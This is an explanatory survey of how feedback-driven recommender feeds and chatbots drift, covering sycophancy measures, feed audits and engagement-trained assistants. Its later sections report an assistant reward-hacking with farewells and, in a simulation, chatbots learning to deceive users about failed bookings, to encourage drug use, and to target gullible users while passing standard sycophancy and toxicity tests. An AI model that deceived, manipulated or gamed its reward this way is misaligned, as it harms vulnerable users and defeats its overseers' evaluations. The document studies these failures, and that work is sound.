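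Averaging the scores assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, which raters may not have intended, so it helps to also publish the share of outputs at each score. The share of outputs in the extreme tail is often the summary most closely related to harm, but it depends on few outputs. If the true share is 2 percent, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will typically miss it by about 0.4 percentage points.

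For an agent with a written persona, the operator can measure how far its posts stray from that description. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *u* is the persona's vector and *v* is the post's,

persona distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The fraction is called cosine similarity, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Feng and colleagues used it on Moltbook, and measured a baseline for unrelated text by pairing posts and comments with the personas of random agents. The median similarity was 0.49, and only 5 percent of pairs exceeded 0.70, so they used 0.70 as the threshold for a genuine match. Without this baseline, a similarity of 0.45 might look like a partial match. Like KL divergence, persona distance doesn't show the direction of the drift, so the operator also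 needs a hostility score.

### What sycophancy scores capture

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a score for one can be a poor predictor of another. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers. In 44 of them, sycophancy included openly agreeing with a user's factual or logical error, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering standards.

The first common measure is agreement with the user's opinion. Counting every agreement overstates sycophancy, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only failures to challenge a claim that needed challenging, so someone must first assess the claim. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead treats any active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning as sycophancy.

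Other tests, such as the SycEval benchmark, check whether a model changes its answer when the user objects. Jiang, Li and colleagues counted similar reversals when the user stated a preference without arguing, and found rates from 5 to 56 percent across 17 models. Single-question tests can miss this behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which found sycophancy in 18 percent of Claude's conversations that included pushback and 9 percent of those that did not. The two groups of conversations may differ in other ways, so pushback may not explain the whole gap.

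Social validation covers praise, reassurance and approval of what users have done. There is often no right answer to compare these responses with, so Rehani and colleagues built a questionnaire that asks only how the chatbot behaved. They developed it with 877 people, and its eight items form three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. A total score could hide this difference, because it could stay level while flattery rose and enthusiasm fell. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that studies of sycophancy rarely ask people whether they perceive it, a gap the questionnaire addresses.

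These measures can contradict each other. SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social validation, ranked it as the least. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the different behaviours the two benchmarks cover. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) supports that explanation. It found that models represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, and that the researchers could increase or reduce one without affecting the other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall score may need different fixes. An operator should therefore report each behaviour separately.

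The choice of prompts affects all of these scores. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2 percent of answers to users who signalled that they wanted validation, and in 14.0 percent of answers to users who invited criticism. If more users seek validation, the rate in live conversations will rise even if the model stays the same. Evaluators can isolate changes in the model by using a fixed set of prompts, but they need a sample of live conversations to measure what users receive.

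### Absolute and relative changes

The 49 percent that Cheng and colleagues report is a relative figure, so on its own it could mean very different things. People might affirm 40 percent of actions and models about 60 percent, or people might affirm 4 percent and models about 6 percent.

When a behavior is rare, a small increase can look large as a percentage. Llama's four or so extra unsafe posts in El and Zou's experiment amount to a 40 percent increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting changes in percentage points alongside the baselines, which ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. When they put a description of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points. A rise of 0.3 points would multiply the lowest baseline by 2.7 but barely change the highest.

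Ratios and percentage-point differences can rank effects differently. In the Moltbook data that Feng and colleagues analysed, 13.7 percent of comments contained conflict after a hostile post, compared with 3.6 percent otherwise. Among replies to a comment, the shares were 25.9 and 11.1 percent. The first gap is larger as a ratio (3.8 against 2.3), but the second is larger in percentage points (14.8 against 10.1).

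Percentage changes aren't meaningful for some scores. Feng and colleagues report that after agents' most upvoted posts, average similarity to their personas fell from 0.345 to 0.256, a relative decline of 25.8 percent. But unrelated text scored around 0.49, not zero, in the study's random pairings, so the absolute drop of 0.089 is more meaningful than the percentage.

A small absolute change can still matter if the system produces many outputs. For a chatbot that gives a hundred million answers a day, a rise of 0.3 percentage points means 300,000 more bad answers daily. Anyone judging such a system should ask for the rate before and after the change, the number of outputs behind each rate, and the number of outputs that reach users.

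## Judging the risk in recommender systems

Researchers usually test what a ranking algorithm favours by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. If the algorithm's feed contains more angry posts, the ranking favours them. But a single comparison can't show whether the ranking is drifting or whether the posts change the people who read them.

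### What engagement ranking promotes

When Twitter introduced a personalized feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological one as a control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this group to measure amplification, meaning how many more people a set of tweets reached through the personalized feed than through the chronological one. Amplification of 100 percent means twice the reach. Between April and August 2020, the personalized feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six of seven countries. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent.

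Right-leaning content isn't necessarily extreme, however, and parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country. For American news, the results depended on which bias ratings were used. Under one set, partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones, but under another, outlets on the partisan left got unusually little.

Party labels reveal little about a tweet's tone. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American users to rate individual tweets. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's personalized feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together in random order.

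Tweets in the engagement-based feed were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan (further from the political centre) than those in the chronological feed, and also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile toward the reader's political opponents. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement-based feed would be more partisan than about 59 percent of the chronological ones, which is a modest tilt. The gap in anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. On the same assumption, the average political tweet in the engagement-based feed would be angrier than about 77 percent of the chronological ones.

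The comparison controls for whom people follow, but users might still prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts, so Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see each tweet. Users rated the engagement-based selection very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (−0.18 standard deviations). What users would deliberately choose therefore can't fully explain what the ranking promoted.

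Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The reordered feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Because each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, the test could not show what a platform would find by searching all its tweets for civil ones from the other side.

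The audit is an imperfect guide to Twitter as a whole. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one by one, which people don't normally do while scrolling. The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter, using data that volunteers' browsers collected. Political activists wrote 27 percent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 percent in the chronological one. News organizations wrote 11 percent and 27 percent, respectively. These shares show how much a ranking can change the mix of sources, but they don't measure extremity, since an activist can be moderate and a news outlet partisan.

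### Why a reward for reactions favours extreme items

An audit of a commercial feed can't isolate which part of the ranking is responsible for a drift toward extreme content. The news experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* used a ranking formula simple enough to trace. D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how people behave when the ranking doesn't respond to them. For each of four topics (immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies), they showed 432 American participants ten articles about the same event in random order. Participants clicked one article per list and reported whether they would like it on social media, share it, do both or do neither.

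Each step up the list made an article 1.09 times as likely to get the click, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get it as the bottom one. Participants also preferred articles that matched their own stance. Extreme-left participants liked or shared about 50 percent of the articles they clicked and extreme-right participants about 47 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

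The researchers then let participants' responses change the order of the articles. They ran 24 separate lists, three for each combination of topic and ranking formula, and 1,534 participants supplied about 253 clicks per list. Under the plain formula, each click gave an article one point, and everyone saw the same order. Under the engagement formula, a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points, and points affected the order only for readers in the same political group (left, centre or right) as the person who clicked.

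The plain formula promoted centrist news, placing centrist articles at an average position of 2.4 and extreme-right articles at 7.7. Under the engagement formula, right-leaning readers saw extreme-right articles at 3.2 and centrist ones at 5.5. This reordering helps explain the 20 percent rise in clicks on extreme items from readers' own side. Average extremism, the distance of clicked articles from the centre, rose for all four topics, although the rise for climate change was small enough to be due to chance. Readers in the centre did not significantly change what they clicked.

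A bonus much smaller than 100 points, which may be more realistic for real platforms, would have most of the same effect. Suppose extreme readers react to 50 percent of the articles they click and other readers to 35 percent. With a bonus of 100, their clicks earn 51 and 36 points on average, so an extreme reader's click counts 1.42 times as much. With a bonus of 10, the averages are 6 and 4.5, and the ratio is still 1.33. A reward for reactions gives more weight to the people who react most, and an operator can estimate how much more by comparing reaction rates across groups of users.

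The experiment had only three lists for each topic and formula. When three lists are compared with three others, even complete separation gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.05, so comparing whole lists could not produce strong statistical evidence for any single topic. D'Ignazi and colleagues mainly tested individual clicks, which aren't independent because each click affects what the next reader sees. Grouping consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of results, which is reassuring but isn't a substitute for running more lists.

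The experiment also switched on personalization and the bonus together, so the human data can't show their separate effects. In simulations that varied each one, both increased extremism, and personalization had the stronger effect. All four topics were divisive, and participants had to click something. The same model predicts weaker amplification on a service where moderates react as often as people with extreme views.

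Facebook changed its News Feed in a similar direction in 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions". According to D'Ignazi and colleagues, the update gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of people who were not friends. They interpret this as an increase in both the reaction bonus and personalization, which in their model would lead people to click on more extreme news. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not measure Facebook's feed before and after the update.

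### Whether the feed changes people

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users for up to three months. One experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, from about 3.2 percent of Facebook feeds on average to roughly 1.8 percent. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from about 2.6 to 4.4 percent. Facebook's usual ranking was therefore showing users more uncivil posts, but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, than a chronological feed would have.

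Even with these changes, participants' political attitudes did not shift significantly. Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts, which cut political news in the feed by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarized. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) also reports no effects on attitudes.

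The best-documented of these null results concerns like-minded sources, which are friends, pages and groups that share a user's political leaning. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from these sources down the feeds of a random group among 23,377 users, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Like-minded sources then supplied 36 percent of what that group saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and hostility toward the other party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

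People partly compensated, though, by engaging with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw. A recommender that learned from those reactions could start showing more such posts, so an operator who changes a feed once and lets the recommender keep learning may see the change shrink.

Audits of YouTube also suggest that users' own choices matter. Studies that Milli and colleagues review found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This weakens many observers' earlier suspicion that YouTube's recommendations led people to those channels step by step, but a subscription may itself follow from an earlier recommendation.

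Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of that kind of lasting influence in a 2023 experiment on X, in which they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. For the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. For the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, turning it off changed none of these opinions.

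The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo those follows, so an experiment that only turns it off can miss influence the algorithm has already had. For the same reason, a chronological feed may not be a neutral baseline.

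Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from people who kept the default. Reweighting the sample to balance age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control. A liberal who became more centrist would also count as moving in a conservative direction, so such a move is not necessarily toward an extreme. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so some of it may have been movement away from the centre. Hostility toward the other party didn't change significantly in either direction.

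A more targeted experiment did change that hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for one group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another.

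After a week, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than its controls, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. They are also not proportional to the change in exposure, which fell by 91 percent in the first group and rose by only 23 percent in the second. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions.

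Together, the field experiments make a large, rapid effect on most people's politics unlikely. They don't rule out effects of around a tenth of a standard deviation, which could still matter across millions of users, or slower effects that a study lasting weeks or months can't detect. In the center's summary, Stroud and Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, suggest that three months may have been too short, or that people had already spent years on the platforms and had other sources of political information.

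Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but posts with the hostile or antidemocratic attitudes received no more than moderate political ones. A ranking based on engagement could still promote hostility indirectly by favouring political posts, since about a third of those in participants' feeds fell into the hostile group. This indirect effect can't fully explain what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter in 2023, where the ranking selected angrier tweets even among political ones. The two studies used different definitions and periods, so an operator should measure how much hostility increases engagement on its own service.

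### Creators also learn

A feed can drift beyond the range of content it had at launch because creators add new posts. Creators can notice which posts spread and make more like them. This makes them a second learner alongside the platform's model, and they can keep adapting even if the platform never retrains it.

Milli and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues that feeds favour content about prestige, in-groups, morality and emotion because people are inclined to attend to it and learn from it. Outrage at a political opponent fits this description well. If users have learned to write more of what the ranking rewards, a chronological feed would contain the angrier tweets too, so the long-term effect could be larger than the gap between two feeds on a single day. Similarly, Huszár and colleagues expected their figures to understate the effect of personalization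 because their control group saw tweets that people with personalized feeds had shared.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated creators adapting to a fixed ranking system. It used documents for 20 queries in each of six areas: retail, video games, books, web search, news and debate. A language model ranked the documents for each query. A statistical model then compared the documents on 25 features, including length, readability and density of quotations, and identified the five that most clearly distinguished the top tenth. Another language model, instructed not to invent facts, rewrote about 29 percent of the remaining documents to match the top tenth on those five features. The simulation repeated these steps for 20 rounds.

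A separate model scored the quality of the documents. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. In web search, the correlation between resemblance and quality was 0.20, and it fell to 0.10 after 20 rounds. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.07 on average. Rewriting alone is unlikely to explain this. When the researchers replaced the winning features with random targets in three of the areas, the correlation barely changed in retail, rose slightly in debate and fell by 0.04 in news. With the real targets, it fell by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 respectively.

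The documents did not generally get worse. Their average quality was nearly unchanged in several areas and rose in retail. But the link between quality and the features that helped documents win, already weak at the start, became weaker. The study used a language model rather than an audience to rank the documents, and it did not measure extremity. It is evidence that creators can make a fixed ranking a poorer guide to quality, but not that creators become more extreme.

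When competition keeps forcing new edits, a low rate of fabrication per edit can produce a much higher rate per document. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found fabricated content in 3.4 percent, and the overall pass rate did not worsen over time. A document that never reached the top would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4 percent risk, nearly one in five such documents would acquire a fabrication.

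### Which studies observed drift

Most of this research compares two conditions once. The exceptions follow different parts of the loop.

| Study | Period | What could adapt | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | About 250 clicks per list | The order of ten articles | Drift from a random starting order |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 rounds | The documents | Drift in the link between ranking and quality, not in extremity |
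| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Users' opinions and the accounts they followed | Effect of one switch, with a lasting change in accounts followed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week of changed feeds | Users' feelings | Effect of one change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months | Users' attitudes and engagement | One change, no measurable effect on attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | Snapshots over two weeks | Nothing tracked over time | One-off difference between feeds |
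| Huszár and colleagues | Four and a half months | Nothing tracked over time | One-off difference between feeds |

The clearest case of drift toward extreme material is therefore a small experiment with a fixed set of articles. Its human data cover the later part of each run, and the evidence for the course of the drift comes from simulations. In these, extremism levelled off after 200 to 300 clicks, as the reweighting model predicts for a fixed set of items, but it might not level off in a commercial feed.

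Twitter had kept a control group on a chronological feed since 2016, so it could have measured each year the gap in partisan news between that group and users with the ranked feed, and checked whether it was growing. Huszár and colleagues reported the gap for a single period in 2020. Yearly measurements would still have missed any change in what creators posted, because their tweets reached both groups. Twitter would also have needed to score a random sample of all new tweets each year to detect that change.

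## Judging the risk in assistants trained on user reactions

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' reactions can directly change its tone, its advice and how often it tells the truth. Public evidence from live products is scarce, and much of it comes from Meta.

### Meta's test with hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot from the same 70-billion-parameter model. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. During training, the model repeatedly wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to the usual KL penalty. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

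| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent in the moderate version (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 18.7 percent) and by 28 percent in the aggressive one (18.7 to 37.4 percent). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts and leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance, but the aggressive version's is probably too large for that.

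The helpfulness score comes from a reward model built on annotators' preferences. The score has no natural zero, so the drops of 4 and 16 percent that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. In a reward model of this type, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0.25 means they would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56 percent of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

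Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, but tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further, so some of the increase may be noise. A plausible cause, though, is that the heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but the problem hardly changed.

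The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. A grateful user might now be wished a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Cheerfulness isn't the same as flattery, and the results listed for the three versions include no measure of sycophancy or factual accuracy. Either could have got worse unnoticed, especially as the heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

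Training on hearts also led to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began to overuse farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

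These farewells make the gain in hearts harder to interpret. Suppose conversations last ten messages and one in a hundred ends with a heart, or one heart per thousand messages. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight messages, the rate rises by 25 percent even though no more users leave hearts. Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, so shorter conversations could explain part of their result. Counting hearts per user as well would help separate this effect from an increase in the number of hearts users leave. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related weakness of live tests, in which a model raises its score by steering users toward prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better.

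Han and colleagues also used a language model to sort prompts by purpose. Among the ten most common purposes, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People in these conversations may be lonely or distressed, and there is often no fact to check. Because the breakdown is by topic rather than by user, it could hide a small group of users whom the new versions served badly.

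### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The heart experiment compared three strengths of one training run, so it can't show how changes build up over successive updates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight publicly between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests.

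The main training reward was a prediction of which reply paid annotators would find more engaging. The team also built models to predict five user reactions, including hearts, but used only two, thumbs up and whether the user kept chatting, and only to choose training examples. Users' behaviour also influenced the model through A/B tests, which the team used to compare training methods and adopt one that increased engagement.

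Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 to under 18 percent. Both changes from the first version were sustained, so they count as drift, even though Meta wanted them. Nie and colleagues do not list flattery or falsehood among their main response measures.

Version 12 shows how such a process can go wrong. Meta's reward model for user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. The reward model for internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. Emoji use had risen sharply. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward replies the reward model could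 not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions.

The A/B test caught this failure because users engaged less, so it would have missed a version that harmed users while engaging them more. Flattery could easily have that effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic.

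### What different reactions reward

Chai's 2023 method of choosing among candidate replies lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company also compared reward models that predicted different reactions, testing each on a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot used no reward model.

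| Reaction that the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In Chai's tests, the reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. Conversation length can therefore be a poor proxy even for a company's commercial goal. Chai measured engagement, ratings and retention, but reported no measure of harm.

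Votes are another possible reward. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment's score would be at least 40 percent of the score of the comment above it. The model was right 71 percent of the time. They then used it to train six open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, once on prompts from ordinary chats and once on Reddit conversations. The table shows how many of the six scored worse after training than before.

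| Measure | Worse after training on ordinary chats | Worse after training on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Stereotype bias | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Sycophancy | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Truthfulness | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A reward based on Reddit votes can make a model more or less toxic, depending partly on the prompts used in training. With ordinary chat prompts, the reward made most of the models less toxic, and Falcon-7B's toxicity score fell from 0.068 to 0.038. With Reddit conversations as prompts, it raised toxicity in three models and lowered it in three.

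The sycophancy results are weak evidence in either direction. The decrease with ordinary prompts was not statistically significant, and three of the four increases with Reddit conversations were tiny. The bias scores are hard to interpret because Scott and Roberts treat lower scores as better, even below zero. Five of the six models started below zero, so they already favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes. Training on ordinary chats lowered all five scores further. If zero is neutral, these models became more extreme on this scale, even though the table lists them as improved.

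The loss of truthfulness is the most worrying result. It affected all six models when they were trained with ordinary prompts. That training used no Reddit text, so the reward itself may have favoured popular misconceptions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, so it is less likely that the models had simply forgotten facts. Scott and Roberts write that truthfulness fell in every condition, but their figures show that three models improved after training on Reddit conversations. They also did not train a comparison model on shuffled votes, so some of these changes could come from the retraining itself.

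More accurate predictions of votes did not make the reward safer. Giving the reward model each comment's community and posting time raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 percent. But training Falcon-1B with this reward raised its toxicity score from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas training it with the less accurate reward lowered the score to 0.041.

### A simulation of the whole loop

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to check whether a chatbot had learned to manipulate people, which none of the experiments above did. They had a language model write about 128,000 starting prompts for conversations in four settings.

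| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Leave out the dangers and encourage it |
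| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

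At the start, the chatbot rarely did anything harmful except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One trained version told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea. Such answers arose from random variation in the chatbot's own replies, not from examples it had been shown, and the ratings then reinforced them. The chatbot often agreed with users' politics even before this training, and the ratings made it do so more. That initial agreement is consistent with *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in earlier stages of training.

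The simulation is artificial in ways that favour this outcome. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful step in the action-advice setting go on to have a good experience. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The chatbot was also small, but Williams and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier version of the paper that training made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful too, including one with 27 billion parameters. The result is therefore not limited to one small model, though it may not carry over to today's leading assistants, which are far more capable and have had different safety training.

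### When few users can be manipulated

In those runs, every simulated user could be swayed into rewarding harmful replies, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned to give them. Many real people would rate a difficult truth higher, especially in therapy talk. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk setting with only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. A short profile at the start of each conversation described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

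The trained chatbot encouraged the harmful impulses of the 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers tested it with two versions of a chef worried about his temper that differed only in character traits. It praised the independent chef for facing the problem and told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame.

A short calculation shows why the profile matters so much. Suppose that a harmful reply gains *g* rating points with a user who can be manipulated and loses *l* points with anyone else. If *q* is the probability that the current user can be manipulated, the harmful reply earns more on average when

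*qg* > (1 − *q*)*l*.

Without any information about the user, *q* is 0.02, and the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. With a profile that reliably identifies the user, *q* is close to 1, and almost any gain is enough. When few users are vulnerable, training is therefore less likely to reward harmful replies given to everyone, but it can still reward harmful replies targeted at those few. Estimating drift from the covariance between extremity and reward can miss this targeted harm. The covariance can be negative across all users, because most people dislike harmful replies, while it is strongly positive among the few who reward them.

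The chatbot learned to target gullible users even without a description of their character. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of users who could and could not be manipulated, Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits with a favourite colour, red for those who could be manipulated and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they continued. With this less clear signal, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who could be manipulated, and also in 20 percent of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded harmful behaviour.

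### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test, all scored so that higher is worse. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the chatbot's feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive depending on what the user says about it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes a sentence 25 times, and the test records whether any completion is toxic.

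| Therapy-talk chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users open to manipulation | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2 percent open to manipulation | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data added to training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When all users were open to manipulation, two of the three test scores worsened, rising by half, which an operator with scores from before training could have noticed. But the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored slightly better than it had before training. The test questions contained no profile of a gullible user, so they never triggered the harmful behaviour.

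A random sample of live conversations would be more informative but could still miss the problem. If 2 percent of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. A reviewer who does see a few will still need to recognise them as a pattern among many good answers.

The harmful behaviour carried over to situations not used in training. A chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on booking requests. The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning almost never led it to give better advice.

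### Why the remedies fell short

The researchers tried adding conversations from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the chatbot learned nearly as much harmful behaviour in therapy conversations as it did without them. The last row of the table shows that the chatbot trained with safety data also had the best score on every test, so an operator who relied on those scores would have released it with more confidence than the original.

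The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth variant, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no variant worked best in every case.

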